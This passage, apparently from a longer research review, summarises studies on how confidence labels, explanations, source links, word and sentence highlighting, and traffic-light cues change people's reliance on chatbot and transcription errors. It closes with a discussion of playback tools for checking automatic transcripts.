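That last result is less discouraging than the small effects on the first ratings, because a confidence label is meant to help people before they know an answer is wrong. The experiment also measured only opinions about a screenshot. Participants couldn't follow a link and didn't have to decide on a dose, so the experiment could have missed that a label might prompt some people to check an answer without much changing their rating of it.

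Misleading labels did reduce trust, by 0.57 points on average among people who had seen a high-confidence signal and by 0.41 among those who had seen a low one. The fall was steepest when a confident answer turned out to be wrong. Warren and colleagues suggest that developers might prefer cautious ratings for this reason. But a rating that is too low makes people doubt right answers, and evidence about hedging suggests that this harm can outweigh the benefit when the chatbot is usually right.

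### Explanations, links and contradictions

Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked. In a later paper by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 16 people each used ChatGPT to answer three questions while thinking aloud. Their final answers agreed with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and nine of the 13 where it was wrong. Several people judged an answer by how well ChatGPT explained it.

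The researchers then offered follow-up prompts, such as "I think you are wrong. Try again". These rarely helped. In 44 of 47 cases, people kept their answer, although their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Some attributed their increased confidence to ChatGPT repeating its answer, but this is weak evidence that the answer is correct, since models repeat some errors every time.

Checking sources was more useful. Across both parts of the study, people got the right answer in 11 cases where ChatGPT was wrong, and they had checked its sources in seven of those. One person had to work out how many grains of rice would go on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and the person believed its answer until they looked at the sources. But in four of the 30 cases where people checked sources, they still ended up with ChatGPT's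 wrong answer.

People who open sources may be more careful to begin with, so the researchers followed up with a controlled experiment. A fictional assistant called Theta answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, and got four right. Its answers came with or without an explanation and with or without links, and each participant saw every combination once. The researchers asked participants not to do their own searches, so the links were their only way to check.

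Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Links reduced reliance on wrong answers, and so did contradictions that people could see in the explanation. In the smaller study, for example, ChatGPT wrote that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, and also that each had hosted them twice. The effect of explanations matches the results from medical students, whose confidence rose just as much after a misleading explanation as after a correct one.

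The choice of questions may have exaggerated the overreliance. The researchers kept only the yes-or-no questions that fewer than half of a pilot group answered correctly, a worse result than guessing would give. A wrong answer from Theta therefore often matched the one people already leaned towards. Many confabulations, by contrast, concern matters on which the user has no opinion.

Blanchard and colleagues sensibly suggest that the two features differ because a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without helping the user check it. A contradiction reveals an error without the user having to open a source. Developers can't make wrong answers contradict themselves, but a program could generate several answers and show the user where they disagree. This would miss errors that the model repeats across answers.

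The benefit of a link also depends on whether people open it. In the hedging experiment, Kim and colleagues logged a click on at least one link in roughly a third of cases, but participants reported basing their answer on their own reading of the linked sources in about two thirds. Some of the gap may come from people who read only the titles. One participant explained that if a link's title gave the same answer as the AI, "then I assumed it was the right answer", so a list of plausible titles would affect someone like that much as an explanation does.

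Showing the relevant passage next to the claim could help with this. The people Warren's group interviewed liked designs that quoted the source, because a quotation shows which part of the answer came from it and saves them from searching a page. Warren and colleagues also cite fact-checking research in which people engaged more with evidence in a drop-down panel than with ordinary links. The program has to copy the quotation directly from the page, because if the model writes it, the user has one more piece of text to check.

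### Marks on words and sentences

Highlighting is meant to show readers which part of an answer is doubtful, which a link or confidence score for the whole answer doesn't do. Its results depend heavily on what the colour represents.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three ways of showing uncertainty with a display that showed none. Their analysis covers 192 American graduates who had used language models and did not work in medicine. Each participant saw eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, and four of the answers were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, another saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step, and a third saw the answer's words shaded red, with darker shades for greater uncertainty. All participants could open links or search the web from the same page.

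The shading came from the probabilities of the tokens. For a word made up of several tokens, the program averaged the logarithms of their probabilities and computed

uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log-probability)

For example, a word split into three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 gets a score of 0.26. The score measures how unlikely the word was according to the model, so a true but unusual word can score higher than a false but common one.

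| Display | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Score for each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

No display made people more accurate. Shading raised their agreement with the AI from about 83% to 89% when its answers were right and from about 52% to 57% when they were wrong. People may have assumed that the many unshaded words had been approved, but the researchers don't establish the reason. Participants disagreed about whether the colours were useful.

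People who saw the diagram of reasoning steps checked outside sources less often. They opened links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without any scores, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. One said there was no need to verify because the tool had summarised the key information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge reliability without outside sources. If so, they did not judge it any better, since their accuracy was about the same.

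Bo and colleagues got similar results with highlighted words. Of the three changes they tested, highlighting had the least effect on reliance, and people liked the advice less with it. They do cite earlier work on information search in which highlighting reduced overreliance. But single words are poor units to highlight because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a single token rarely amounts to a fact that anyone could verify, and a score for "was" or "a" is uninformative.

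Kamei and colleagues had better results with whole sentences, which they marked after checking them against documents. Twelve people in Japan read answers about fictional companies and took a short quiz on each, with five minutes per text and the source documents one click away. Some answers contained a planted error. Each person used four displays:

- Without marks, people got 78.1% of the quiz questions right.
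- With one colour for every suspect sentence, they got 84.4%.
- With one colour for sentences that contradicted the documents and another for unsupported ones, they got 87.5%.
- With the two colours and a short explanation of each mark, they got 86.9%.

The two-colour display reduced wrong quiz answers from 21.9% to 12.5%. Most of the improvement came with the first colour. The further improvement with the second could be due to chance, and the explanations added no measurable benefit.

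The participants nevertheless ranked the display with explanations as the most useful. They also opened the documents less often with it, about nine times per 20 texts compared with 12 for the two-colour display. That difference is uncertain, but it is consistent with people opening fewer links when they saw a diagram of the reasoning. In both cases, people may have read the interface's account of the evidence instead of the evidence itself. A company that chose a display by asking users which they preferred would have added the explanations without improving accuracy.

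These marks probably helped when the shaded words did not for two reasons. GPT-5 had compared each sentence with the documents, so a mark usually meant the claim was wrong. About 85% of the sentences it flagged contained a planted error, and it missed none of the planted errors. People could also settle any doubt in seconds by opening the right document. Few users outside a company's own records system have either advantage.

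To test the effect of wrong marks, the researchers gave the same people 20 more texts and reversed the labels on ten of them. People answered 78.6% of the questions correctly on those ten and 90.0% on the others. The lower figure is almost the same as the score without any marks, so reversed marks may only cancel the benefit, but the comparison is loose because the texts were different and this test always came last. There were also only 12 participants, and they knew that the marks could be wrong.

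### Traffic lights for physicians

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Pakistan that found a benefit from a signal specific to each case. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each. The researchers had planted a serious error in three of the six recommendations. One group received the recommendations alone, and the other also saw two cues. The group that saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

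The first cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, displayed at the top of the panel. The second was a coloured light for the particular recommendation. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and a program averages the three ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

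Suppose ChatGPT's test accuracy is 80%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 40% average 75%, so the light is red. Ratings of 95%, 95% and 80% average 90%, so the light is orange. A single rating of 99% is enough to prevent a green light. Red lights will also be rare if the three raters seldom go below 90%, which is a risk because models tend to be overconfident.

The 7.6-point gain is substantial, about half the 14-point drop that flawed advice caused in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. Reviewers, who did not know which group a physician was in, scored the list of possible diagnoses, the findings for and against them, and the proposed next steps, as well as the final diagnosis. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it would be about 15 points on each of those.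 Everyone in the trial had already been trained to use language models, so the cues must have added something that the training had not supplied.

This trial does not show which cue produced the effect, because the same group received both. The accuracy figure is the same for every case, so it resembles a general warning, and general warnings have done little elsewhere. The light varies with the case and can point to the bad ones, so it is the likelier cause, but this is a guess. Testing it would take four groups, with one receiving neither cue, one only the figure, one only the light, and one both.

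The planted errors may also have made the light look more reliable than it would be in a clinic. The researchers inserted them into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the three models were rating mistakes that none of them had made. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would be rating advice from a model in its own family, and it may well give a confident rating to an error that such a model made confidently. The other two models come from different companies and should catch some of these errors, but they will make others themselves.

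In an invented example, ten of 100 recommendations contain an error, and the light is red for eight of these and for nine of the 90 sound ones. A physician who checks only the 17 red cases can find eight errors, whereas checking 17 at random would find fewer than two on average. So the light helps a lot overall. But the other two errors have an orange or green light, and a physician who would have hesitated over one of them may now let it through. The nine false alarms take time to check and could lead a physician to drop good advice.

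An average score combines all these effects, but the registration also planned to compare cases with different lights, which should show any harm from a falsely reassuring light. The researchers sensibly kept ordinary safety warnings on the screen even when the light was green, although the evidence on general warnings gives little reason to expect them to help much.

### Marks and playback for transcripts

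An interface could mark doubtful words in an automatic transcript in the same way. The shaded medical answers are the closest comparison among these trials, and their results were not encouraging. Shading by probability could work even worse for speech, because Whisper often assigns high confidence to words that nobody said. Those words would stay unmarked, and a rare surname that the speaker did say might be shaded dark red.

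A probe that reads the recogniser's internal activity would be a better basis for the marks. But with one invention per hundred clips, only about six in every hundred flags from the best-documented probe would be right. A reviewer would need a quick way to dismiss the other 94.

Checking a transcript requires listening to the recording. Someone without the recording can judge a phrase only by how likely it is in general, which is also what caused the recogniser's error. If the recogniser turned a muffled "take two" into "thank you" because people say "thank you" so often, a reader will find "thank you" natural for the same reason.

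Someone reading only the transcript can notice invented text that is out of place, but not invented text that fits the conversation. If a patient denies having chest pain in one consultation, and the speech recogniser inserts the same denial during a pause in another, the two transcripts can be identical. Neither a careful reader nor a second language model can then tell which one is false. Someone can find out by checking the recording, unless the product has deleted it.

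If the recording has been kept, synchronised playback makes a transcript quick to check. The software stores the time of each word, and clicking on a word plays the recording from that moment. A reviewer who clicks on an invented sentence hears silence or a passing car instead of the words. A program usually generates the times too, and they may be least reliable around invented words, so the player should start a few seconds early.

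Marks and playback are most useful together. In the earlier example of 10,000 clips, the probe flagged about 920 and caught 58 or 59 of the 100 inventions. At the average HALAS clip length of about seven and a half seconds, a reviewer would need nearly 21 hours to hear all 10,000 clips but less than two to hear the flagged ones. The other 41 or 42 inventions would remain in the text, which would now look as if someone had checked it.

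A fair trial of such a tool would use mostly correct transcripts and compare plain text, text with playback, and text with both playback and marks. It would measure how many inventions reviewers removed, how many real words they deleted, and how long they took. It should also test whether reading the transcript changes what people hear, since someone who has just read "thank you" may hear it in a mumble. If it does, the software could hide the marked words until the reviewer has played the audio and typed what they heard.
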